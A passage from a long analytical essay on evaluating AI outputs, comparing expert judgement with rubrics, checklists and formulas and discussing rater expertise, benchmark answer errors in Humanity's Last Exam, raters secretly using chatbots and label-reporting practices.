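But a precedent doesn't show which of its features matter. In Hart's example, a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out whether he must use the same hand, or put his hat under the seat as his father did. He can usually work this out by common sense, but a rater may find it harder to say whether the dosing precedent is about medicine, children or wrong numbers in general.

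Suppose a user asks how long to boil dried red kidney beans, and a detailed reply says six minutes when it should say ten. The error seems slight if the rater compares it to the whisking case, since a cooking time is wrong by four minutes, but not if the rater compares it to the dosing case, since it could make somebody ill. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, whom Hart quotes, called this a "competition of opposite analogies". A search tool that matches similar wording might find only the whisking case, leaving the rater unaware of the conflict.

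If one rater follows the whisking case and another follows the dosing case, the store of precedents will soon contain two conflicting verdicts on beans, and a third rater can cite either. Courts limit such conflicts by following earlier rulings and having higher courts review lower ones. A rating project could similarly give one person the authority to overrule a precedent and mark it as overruled.

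Recording reasons also helps. Razeghi recommends keeping track of why one principle overrode another, as judges do in their written opinions. If the whisking entry reads "slight, because at worst the sauce fails", a rater can see that it doesn't cover the beans. But it can also be unclear whether a reason applies. Hollandaise contains lightly cooked egg yolks, so a failed sauce may not be the worst outcome if the user is pregnant.

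## Can rule-following do the work of expert judgement?

A rule that fails in some cases can still do better overall than the expert it replaces. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s, mostly on predictions such as whether a patient will recover, and simple rules have done very well.

### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and a statistical formula predicted the same outcomes. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well. Grove and colleagues (2000) analysed 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 65.

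The formula can be simple. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that adding up the relevant factors with equal weights often predicts outcomes better than people do. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students. An equally weighted sum of test score, previous grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college had a correlation of 0.48.

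Dawes still saw a role for experts, because he thought people are good at choosing what to look at and recording it, but bad at combining the information. One of his examples is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. They scored several features of each sample, then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the feature scores did. A rubric divides the work in much the same way, with an expert choosing the criteria and arithmetic producing the total.

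Meehl allowed for exceptions to following a formula. A formula might predict with near certainty that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. However, experts who may override a formula tend to find such exceptions too often.

In these studies, researchers could check predictions against an outcome, such as whether a patient relapsed. Most rating projects have no such outcome. No later event shows which of two replies about a care home was better, so nobody can show that a rubric beats the expert in the way Meehl could show it for a formula.

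Occasionally, rubric scores can be checked against an outcome. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared rubric scores with business conversion rates. Some criteria correlated strongly with the conversion rate, while others had almost no relation to it and only diluted the total score.

### Less noise, possibly more bias

Much of a formula's advantage comes from consistency. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), use that word for unwanted differences between judgements of the same case. At one insurance company, two underwriters who priced the same risk typically differed by 55%, when the executives had expected about 10%. The book splits error into two parts:

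average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose physicians score chatbot replies out of 20. Their scores are right on average but have a standard deviation of 3, so the mean squared error is 9. A rubric reduces the standard deviation to 1 but omits a criterion, which makes scores 2 points too high on average. The mean squared error falls to 1 + 4 = 5, so the rubric is an improvement. If the omission made scores 4 points too high instead, the error would rise to 1 + 16 = 17. Measures of agreement between raters wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the standard deviation is 1 in both.

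A point scheme can reduce the noise in grading. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal exams, reports that on one German mock exam, graders' marks for a script were spread over 5.25 points of an 18-point scale without a point scheme and 2.94 points with one. Averaging several graders' marks also reduces noise, and it needs no rules. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, one professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, but the average of all 17 reached 0.96. These figures are intraclass correlations, which measure roughly how much of the variation in grades comes from the essays rather than the graders. But few developers can pay for 17 professors per answer, and a point scheme is much cheaper.

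Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would keep expert judgement, but they advise people to assess separate aspects of a case independently before forming an overall view.

### What experts can't put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others but can't explain how. Polanyi added that a witness who can't describe a face can still assemble a likeness from a police collection of noses and mouths. People can therefore use examples and choices to convey some of what they can't describe, which is a point in favour of comparison labels.

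Royce Sadler, who studied how universities mark student work, applied a similar idea to grading in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009). Teachers regularly see essays that do well on every criterion but aren't very good, and brilliant ones that score poorly. Sadler explains this by pointing out that criteria overlap, and that some matter only for a particular piece of work, so the teacher notices them only while reading it. The participants whose criteria drifted in the study by Shankar and colleagues had the same experience with tweets.

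Zou and Xu (2026) make a mathematical version of the complaint in *Creative Quality Alignment*. They object that a weighted sum treats the parts of a story as independent, when a character's psychology shapes the plot and the plot limits the tone. They report that their own attempt to break creative judgement into a tree of separate items failed, though one team's failure is weak evidence. Dawes's results suggest that adding scores works when more of each factor is better, or at least no worse, whatever the other factors are. That is roughly true of grades and test scores, but more dialogue improves some stories and ruins others. A rubric's author can partly solve this with a criterion that requires several things together, so the objection applies to simple addition and not to rules in general.

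Chen and colleagues describe a broader proof that, for any fixed, finite set of criteria, some standard of quality is completely uncorrelated with it. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof doesn't show that the standard physicians or teachers actually use is one of the uncorrelated ones, and a developer who writes new criteria for each question isn't relying on one fixed set.

### Checklist or overall rating?

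Medical schools have compared checklists with expert impressions. In a study by Hodges and colleagues (1999), 14 medical students, 14 family practice residents and 14 experienced family physicians interviewed actors playing patients. An examiner marked each interview on a yes/no checklist and also gave an overall rating. The experienced physicians got the best overall ratings and the worst checklist scores.

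The usual explanation is that experienced doctors form a hypothesis early and skip questions that wouldn't change it, while a checklist gives a point for every question asked. This is plausible, but the three groups' diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the study doesn't show that the experienced doctors reached better conclusions. A confident manner that comes with age may also have impressed the examiners.

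Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with experts' overall ratings in a practical exam for surgical trainees. The overall ratings were more consistent from one task to the next and better at separating junior from senior trainees. Giving the experts a checklist as well didn't improve their overall ratings. A later review of many such exams by Ilgen and colleagues (2015) was more favourable to checklists. Examiners agreed with one another about equally well with either method, although the overall ratings were still more consistent across tasks.

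*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on AI output. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in analytical depth, precision, nuance and three other respects. Fifty-one lawyers took part. For each task, a lawyer either scored the three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

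| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Intended better answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 for the intended order and 0 for no relation to it. This measure makes the difference look enormous, partly because pooling judgements magnifies a small advantage in accuracy. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, but if each is right 54% of the time, the majority is right about 64% of the time.

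Length accounts for much of the lawyers' success. The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated some of the weaker ones to be longer than the better ones and had lawyers compare the pairs again. They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that applies to all the comparisons, lawyers would have picked the intended answer about 56% of the time if length had not helped them, hardly more often than with the rubric. But a thorough legal answer may need to be longer, so it would be wrong to treat all of this effect as bias.

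Nagl adds that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, and that the instructions changed every quality at once, while real answers differ in which legal issues they cover. The lawyers' marks support this criticism. When they scored answers of different levels on the same criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rubrics seem to have checked mostly for things that all three levels contained, rather than for depth and nuance. Comparing pairs also helped the most senior lawyers least, which fits poorly with the tacit-knowledge explanation.

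Rubrics can also favour whatever is easiest to agree on. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three readers scored Korean essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. Essays by models averaged 18.35 points more than those by students, and spelling and appropriate register accounted for 8.19 of those points. Students came first or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing, where the readers agreed only weakly. There were only six student essays, so the size of the gap means little. But a developer who dropped the criteria with low agreement, a common way to tidy up a rubric, would have removed the ones on which students did best.

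### How much of a preference can criteria capture?

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to put numbers on Polanyi's idea. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had made in the ordinary course of things, such as accepting a paper, merging a piece of code or upvoting a joke. This gave them 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. For each task they built three predictors:

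- **Verifiable:** computer programs check the text, for example whether code passes its tests.
- **Articulable:** a model judge also applies criteria written in words, such as whether every step of a proof is justified.
- **Full:** a language model learns from the texts and the verdicts themselves, with the criterion scores as extra information.

The "articulability gap" is what the full model can predict but the criteria can't. To avoid underestimating the criteria, the researchers used several algorithms to propose new ones from examples until further proposals added almost nothing.

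They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that criteria capture is

(AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For votes on Reddit short stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore achieved about 57% of the full model's gain over 0.5 (0.165 / 0.292).

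| Field | Share captured by criteria | Variation within the field |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | At least 85% | 72% to 92%, depending on the task |
| Mathematics | At least 85% | 74% to 92%, depending on the task |
| Law, journalism | At least 85% | |
| Humour | About 85% | |
| Peer review | 61–66% | 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance, 58% for citations |
| Creative writing | 61–66% | No gap for best-of lists, 57% for readers' votes |

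Criteria such as misdirection and a good reveal predicted votes on jokes well, although the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Programs alone captured from 13% to 80% of the preference. In mathematics, programs that checked for correctness barely predicted which answer the person asking would accept, perhaps because most of the answers were correct. Criteria about clear, complete steps did better.

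The gap was smallest where experts had picked the best texts from a pool and largest where a community had voted. It also tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision. Spangher and colleagues link this to the idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to a group and changes too quickly for anyone to write down. The result is fairly encouraging for rubrics, which usually aim to express the judgement of a few experts rather than the taste of a crowd.

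The gap affects choices. When the full model and the criteria favoured different papers from the same group, the full model picked the better-cited paper 4.4 times as often as the criteria did. When they disagreed on answers to mathematics questions, the full model picked the accepted answer 1.4 times as often. The researchers also worry that training a chatbot on written criteria would push it away from qualities that nobody wrote down. In a pool of mostly machine-written texts, the full model's favourite was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's favourite was at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. The difference is modest, and the researchers did not train a chatbot this way or ask people which of these texts they preferred.

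It is less clear that the gap consists of things people can't put into words. Two people who read texts with a large gap noticed clear writing, a twist at the end and novelty, all of which a rubric could describe in ordinary words. But a model judge that sees one paper at a time can't tell whether the paper's idea is new, whereas the full model has read thousands of others. Some of what looks like tacit knowledge may therefore be context that the judge lacks.

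The estimates also depend on how much of the full model's success is genuine. The model can use accidental signals, such as the topic or time of a post, which the researchers worked hard to remove. For the Reddit stories, removing them lowers the full model's score towards an estimated floor of 0.73. The paper puts the uncaptured share for this task at 34–43%, but it would be about 28% if the score were at that floor. The labels are also imperfect, because citations partly measure attention, and whether code is merged depends on the maintainer's priorities as well as the code's quality.

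For guideline writers, the most important limitation is that no expert wrote any criteria for this study. Algorithms proposed the criteria or took them from a collection of about 53,000 published ones. Spangher and colleagues accept that an expert might write better criteria, and they don't claim to have measured a person's tacit knowledge. But they have good evidence that a long list of automatically gathered criteria misses something that a model can learn from examples.

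### When the answer is already known

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Six inexpensive model judges used rubrics to grade model-written answers to 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams. Lin uses "rubric" for the whole scoring standard, including the official answer where there is one. With the rubric in hand, the choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. Six more expensive judges gave almost the same scores.

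Lin then removed parts of the standard for 12 of the questions:

| What the judges received | Reliability (ICC) |
|---|---|
| Official answer with criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Once the judges had the official answer, the criteria made no measurable difference. Without the criteria or the official answer, the judges gave higher marks and agreed less. They could still tell good answers from poor ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out themselves, but their scores were close together on questions where they needed the official answer.

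This is narrow evidence for the claim in the title. Only five of the 12 questions separated the answers well in the first place, and three were essays with no official answer to remove. On essays, the judges gave every model nearly the same mark, even with a 26-level rubric. No human graded anything, so the study shows that the judges agreed but not whether an examiner would have agreed with them. However, the judges did give the official answers 99% of the marks on average, and they gave empty sheets no marks.

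Model judges can agree with people much less when there is no answer key. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. Agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people on answer quality, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective rubrics. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric's wording brought model judges closer to one another but no closer to people.

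Criteria can also matter when there is an official answer. Nagl describes a study of German law exams in which GPT-5's grades agreed more with human graders' when it was given the sample solution, more still when it was given the grading scheme instead, and most when it was given both. Most of the marks for a legal answer are for the steps, and a sample solution doesn't show how many points each step is worth. The finding is fragile because GPT-5.1's agreement with human graders fell when it was given the same material.

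Spangher and Lin contradict each other less than their titles suggest. In most of Lin's questions, an exam board had already decided the right answer and the judges only had to match it, whereas nobody had decided the right answers for Spangher's tasks. The studies overlap on prose, where both found that written criteria did poorly. The fever-medicine question is mostly like Lin's, because the label on the bottle gives the right answer. Judging whether the reply would reassure a frightened parent is closer to Spangher's tasks.

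### Can a model write the rubric?

If accurate ratings depend mostly on the scoring standard, it matters who writes it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model judges on 1,147 pairs of answers. The judges picked the answer that people preferred 39–57% of the time without a rubric, 47–60% with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73–85% with human-written rubrics. Generating more rubrics or refining them repeatedly didn't close the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics.

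One request was for the savings on "120000 for 30 year", with no interest rate given. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded an answer that assumed 3%. A model writing a rubric for the fever-medicine question could easily make the same mistake and penalise a reply that asks for the child's weight.

Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, often ones where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap on everyday answers is probably smaller. But a bad rubric can make judgements less accurate. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%.

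Newer methods get closer to the experts' scores without fully matching their knowledge. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) generates rubrics for financial research that rank answers much as expert rubrics do, but across three benchmarks, only 41–81% of the experts' criteria had a generated counterpart that also stated the expected value. Other generators mostly named the right criteria without the values. A criterion such as "States the company's debt" is of little use to a judge who doesn't know the figure, which fits Lin's finding about the official answer. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models capture the general intention of a rubric but miss its finer clinical criteria.

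Matching scores may not be enough either. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) revised answers to HealthBench questions to satisfy model-written rubrics, then scored them with physicians' rubrics. For rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B, the physicians' scores didn't improve at all, although the two kinds of rubric had agreed moderately well on the original answers. Rubrics by Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did little better. When the researchers made answers worse, scores usually fell under both kinds of rubric. On this evidence, model-written rubrics are useful for detecting when a chatbot has got worse, but are a poor target for training it.

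Some researchers use example answers to improve the rubrics a model writes. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model draft several rubrics and keep the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. They then add missing criteria and remove any that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one. The resulting rubrics rank answers 9% more like expert rubrics than the best rival method does. But the method depends on the stronger model giving the better answer. If strong models are more inclined than weak ones to guess when they should ask a question, the method would remove the criterion that penalises guessing.

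In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model's first rubrics for scientific writing scored model-written text above expert-written text. Over several rounds, a second model saw the failures and revised the instructions for writing rubrics. The resulting rubrics scored the expert text higher, including on papers the second model hadn't seen. As a side effect, they also rewarded sections that read like miniature papers. The experts wrote no criteria, but their judgement still shaped the rubrics because the researchers specified that the experts' text should score higher.

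### Does the judgement move to the author?

These results suggest that rules move expert judgement from the rater to the person who writes the rules, rather than replacing it. As Lin puts it, an exam "stores judgment that someone has already exercised". Dawes's formulas also depended on someone who knew which factors to include.

Deciding whether an answer meets a written criterion evidently still takes judgement. If it were a clerical task, two experts would almost never disagree. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts who marked the same answers against the same criteria agreed at a kappa of only 0.589. The best model judges agreed with the experts about as well, at 0.605, much as on HealthBench. Spangher and colleagues mention a similar result from outside AI, in which food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed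 60% of the time. Having the inspectors review one another's work helped, rather than writing more rules.

Raters also have to recognise when one fault outweighs everything else. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model judge, given an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three model-written judgments at 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points. The examiners recognised that these errors, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, overrode the other evidence, while the model judge kept adding up points.

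Any part of an expert's judgement that the guideline's author can't put into words is left out of the score unless the developer collects it some other way, for example with comparison labels. This matters little when the question is how far apart to space doses of a medicine, but much more when it is whether a story is good.

Nagl suggests leaving graders a small share of the points, perhaps a tenth, for an overall judgement that they must justify in writing. This would help them credit an unexpected but sound answer. It wouldn't fix the fever-medicine rubric, which gave the dangerous reply 6 points and the cautious one 3, because a grader with 2 points to give could raise the cautious reply only to 5. Nagl recommends deciding in advance which errors of this kind fail an answer outright, and a physician could quickly write that rule for the fever medicine.

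## When do instructions hide what raters cannot judge?

A guideline can ask for a score that the rater has no sound basis for giving, and most raters will enter one anyway. In a spreadsheet, that score looks the same as one from someone who knew the answer. This can happen even with highly qualified raters if the task keeps them from working as they normally would.

### Good scores, disappointing tools

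For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital for 11 months as they assessed five AI tools for reading medical images. The developers reported high scores, mostly measured against experts' labels. For example, a tool that judges from a hand X-ray whether a child's bones are developing normally had an AUC of 0.989, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But all five tools fell short of the managers' expectations when the hospital tried them.

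Lebovitz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is the result an expert can write down, such as "malignant", and is all that a label records. Know-how is the practical skill of reaching that result, which includes knowing what other evidence to look at and when to order another test.

One of the tools reads a single mammogram, marks the abnormal regions, classifies each as malignant or benign, and gives the whole image a malignancy score. Its developers reported an AUC of 0.93, 0.11 higher than the radiologists'. The managers then learned that the radiologists who read the images for the developers hadn't looked at the patients' earlier mammograms. The developers had arranged this to make the comparison with the tool fair. In the clinic, a radiologist who ignores the earlier images commits malpractice, so if these were the radiologists the tool outperformed,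 they weren't working to the standard hospitals require.

The lack of earlier images probably weakened the claim that the tool outperformed radiologists more than it weakened the labels. Lebovitz and colleagues treat it as a flaw in the labels, but they also list biopsies as the source of the tool's original labels, and a biopsy gives the same result whichever images the radiologist has seen. This know-how wasn't tacit, either. The developers could have put "Compare with earlier images" on one line of a guideline, but they chose to leave it out.

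In the hospital's own trial, the managers took one radiologist's reading as the right answer for most cases, although radiologists often disagree about mammograms and miss up to 12% of US breast cancers at the first screening. When the tool and the radiologist disagreed, the managers often couldn't tell which was right. One manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to discover that a negative result was wrong, but the trial's follow-up lasted three months. The managers never reached a clear verdict on the tool.

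The same weakness makes it hard to say why the five tools disappointed. A poor match with the hospital's labels could mean the tool was bad, the hospital's images differed from those in the developers' data, or the hospital's labels were unreliable. For bone age, radiologists use different reference atlases, and one radiologist may give the same X-ray a different age on another day. The study is good evidence that a high score against expert labels doesn't guarantee a useful tool, but weaker evidence that missing know-how caused the disappointing results.

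The managers still took three of the five tools further. One sorts chest X-rays so that urgent ones come first. Radiologists would still read every X-ray, so a false alarm would do little harm. The managers could accept uncertain labels for this purpose.

### "Rate the parts you understand"

Unlike the radiologists, the contractors who rate Google's Gemini chatbot often lack the right training. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes a rule Google changed in December 2024, which TechCrunch had found in internal guidance for raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. Under the old guideline, raters were supposed to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. Under the new one, they were not supposed to skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note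 that they didn't know the field. They could skip only if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a signed consent form.

One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to "increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Google replied that raters give feedback on style, format and other things as well as content. It added that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work.

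Google's position has some merit, because a rater who knows nothing about medicine can still tell whether a reply is badly laid out or ignores half of the question. The old rule also helped only if a skipped task reached a better-qualified rater. If none was available, the reply got no rating, and medical questions would gradually have disappeared from the data.

But the new rule depends on what happens to the note. Take the two fever-medicine replies again, and suppose raters score them from one to seven. Raters without medical knowledge give the clear, detailed reply a 6 and the cautious one a 4. Raters with medical knowledge notice that the detailed reply puts the doses too close together, so they give it a 2 and the cautious one a 5. If a share q of the raters know medicine, the detailed reply has the higher average when

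2q + 6(1 − q) > 5q + 4(1 − q)

which means when q is below 40%. With one medical rater in five, the dangerous reply averages 5.2 and the cautious one 4.2.

If the notes stay attached to the scores, the developer can rely on the medical raters for the dosing and on all the raters for the layout. Without the notes, the 5.2 means only that most raters liked something about the reply. Aggregating more scores, as Google says it does, makes the 5.2 more precise but no more informative about the medicine. Agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the problem either, because raters who all judge the layout may agree very well.

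In its statement to Engadget, Google didn't say whether the notes stay with the scores. A safer design would have separate fields for accuracy and presentation, with a "cannot judge" option for accuracy. Project Lily's reviewers reportedly have the narrower task of flagging only obvious factual mistakes. That also works if everyone who uses the scores knows the reviewers only looked for obvious mistakes.

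Later accounts suggest the problem didn't end with this one rule. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* summarises interviews in The Guardian with AI raters who had to assess answers on medical matters they weren't qualified to judge. They also complained of vague instructions, little training and unrealistic deadlines. SlashGear's writer, who had done similar work for several firms, also faced unrealistic deadlines. These are a few people's recollections, so they don't show how common the practice is or whether raters could attach a note.

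### Five minutes per question

A guideline can also let qualified raters skip the most important check. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions for testing AI models. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions with answers and explanations, partly for a share of $500,000 in prizes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). A question went to human reviewers only if leading models had failed it.

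The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. Their instructions gave an estimate of three to five minutes per question. They were supposed to check whether the answer made sense as a possible response, but they could skip this if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. In the first round, they scored questions from 0 to 5, mainly for difficulty, level and how much revision was needed. Only a separate "unsure" option mentioned doubts about whether the answer was right. A reviewer could therefore give a question a 5, for "top-notch", without knowing whether its answer was correct.

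This would have mattered less if the reviewers had received a random sample of the submitted questions. But a question with a wrong official answer is very likely to get past the models, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. Suppose 5% of the attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer, and the models never gave the same wrong answer. All 3,500 would have passed, making up 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers. The true figures are unknown, but a filter like this can turn a small error rate into a large one.

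In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that an AI research agent and independent experts checked 321 text-only questions. The audit found published support for about half of the answers and classed another fifth as "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on interpretation.

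Phan and colleagues give lower figures. They report that, in an audit of 300 questions from across the benchmark before its release, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers. In a review of biology, chemistry and health questions after the outside criticism, the rate was about 18%. These reviews used several experts and gave the question's author a chance to reply. When one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. Differences in how the two groups counted disagreements may therefore explain much of the gap.

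Good arguments support the more lenient count. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a crucial source that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. Some questions also draw on the contributors' own experiments, so the published literature may not cover them or may be out of date. But HLE promised answers that are unambiguous and easy to verify. An answer isn't easy to verify if an expert needs the author's unpublished results to see why it is right, even if it is true.

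The disputed answers matter more as models improve. When HLE came out, the best model on the full set scored 8%, so disputed answers could explain up to 15.4 of the 92 percentage points it lost, or about a sixth. The top score on Scale's leaderboard is now 54.8%. If all the disputed answers are wrong and the leading model fails on every one, they account for 15.4 of the 45.2 points it loses, or about a third.

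The five-minute limit was reasonable for a first look at 13,000 questions, but less so for the 2,500 that the organisers kept. If a full solution takes two hours, solving each of those once would take 5,000 hours, a lot of work but feasible for a project with half a million dollars in prizes. Instead, the organisers audited samples before release and did much of the other checking later. They rewarded people who reported errors and hired students from leading universities to solve a sample of the questions in full.

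According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the Center for AI Safety released a new edition, HLE-Rolling, on September 17, 2026, after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The new edition also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a reserve. These need especially careful checking, because a question can look hard when its official answer is wrong, and the replacements could bring the original problem back. The announcement doesn't include a new disagreement rate. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now uses a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, in its index of model intelligence, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

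### Raters who ask a model

A rater who can't judge an answer, or doesn't want to, may ask a chatbot. In September 2026, Cox reported that firms working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for this. One contractor said people "are let go for it all the time". Another shared an apparent termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. That contractor said they had "needed a little boost" in a job they found joyless. Mercor said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Nobody has published how often it happens.

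One internal document bars contractors who check other raters' work for AI use from using detection software, which it calls unreliable, or even Grammarly. Instead, they look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They must not tell a rater what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. An honest rater who writes quickly and tidily will therefore find it hard to answer the accusation.

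These signs appear mostly in written critiques. A rater who pastes two replies into a chatbot and copies its choice of A or B leaves no prose to inspect. The rater can also avoid suspicion by waiting a few minutes before submitting. Comparison labels without a written explanation are therefore probably the easiest kind to fake.

The developer pays raters for judgements that don't depend on a model, and a rater who copies a chatbot's answer removes that independence without the developer knowing. The copied label may be more accurate than the rater's own judgement about fever medicine, but the developer could get a model's answer directly for much less than $50 an hour.

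Many projects openly show raters a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, and chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

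| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five raters also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five raters also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Raters followed the suggestions even when they knew they came from AI. They felt more confident but didn't work faster, although some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They did no better or worse than the other raters on simple checks of whether they had understood the task.

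The researchers then graded the same GPT-4 labels against different sets of majority labels. The F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.47 against labels from raters who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text.

Some of the changes in the raters' labels may have been improvements, because people choosing among 20 labels overlook some that fit, and a suggestion reminds them. The task was subjective, so there is no answer key to check the labels against. But GPT-4's score would also have risen if raters had accepted bad suggestions, so we can't tell from the score whether the labels improved.

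The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about New Yorkers. Without suggestions, raters found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decision on data, making it the least common personal motive. With text suggestions, they found 19, and an analyst would have ranked it joint second.

Schroeder and colleagues tested crowdworkers, and experts may be harder to sway. A developer that wants to use suggestions could still have each rater enter a label before seeing the suggestion. The developer could then test the model against independent labels and measure how often the suggestion changed a rater's mind.

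### What a record would show

Outsiders could spot many of these problems if developers published a few facts about how they collected their labels. Mei and colleagues reviewed 284 papers, and the last column of the table gives the share that reported each fact.

| Fact | What it could reveal | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| The guideline | HLE's reviewers didn't have to verify the answers | 52% |
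| The guideline version behind each score | Which Gemini scores date from before the no-skip rule | Not counted |
| Skip rates, by subject | Where a project lacks qualified raters | Not counted |
| Raters' background | Whether anyone with medical training rated the medical replies | 71% |
| Agreement between raters | How often raters gave different answers | 46% |
| How disagreements were settled | Whether a vote took the place of expertise | 31% |

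Even these figures overstate how much the papers reported, because the reviewers gave a paper credit for any information on a point, however little. For example, a paper that mentioned only its raters' level of education could count as reporting their background. Only 14% of papers reported any criteria for who could take part. The typical paper covered 7 of the 20 facts on the reviewers' list, and no paper covered all of them.

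Reporting may have improved a little. *LongEval* (2023) reviewed 44 earlier papers in which people judged summaries of long texts. Nine (20%) provided the interface or instructions, and 12 (27%) reported agreement. The comparison is rough because the two reviews covered different kinds of papers and counted differently.

The list of 20 doesn't include guideline versions or skip rates. Readers also need the guideline version to interpret a skip rate. When Google told raters to stop skipping specialist prompts, the skip rate presumably fell, but the raters knew no more about medicine than before. After such a change, the useful figure is the share of scores with a note. Tallam's article in the Hindustan Times suggests that buyers of AI systems also ask whether raters worked independently or saw a model's suggestions first.

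Agreement should be measured before adjudication. In HLE's review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate of disputed answers was 25% when one expert's dissent was enough to count an answer as disputed, and 18% after the full procedure. A reader who sees only the 18% can't tell how many other answers an expert had disputed.

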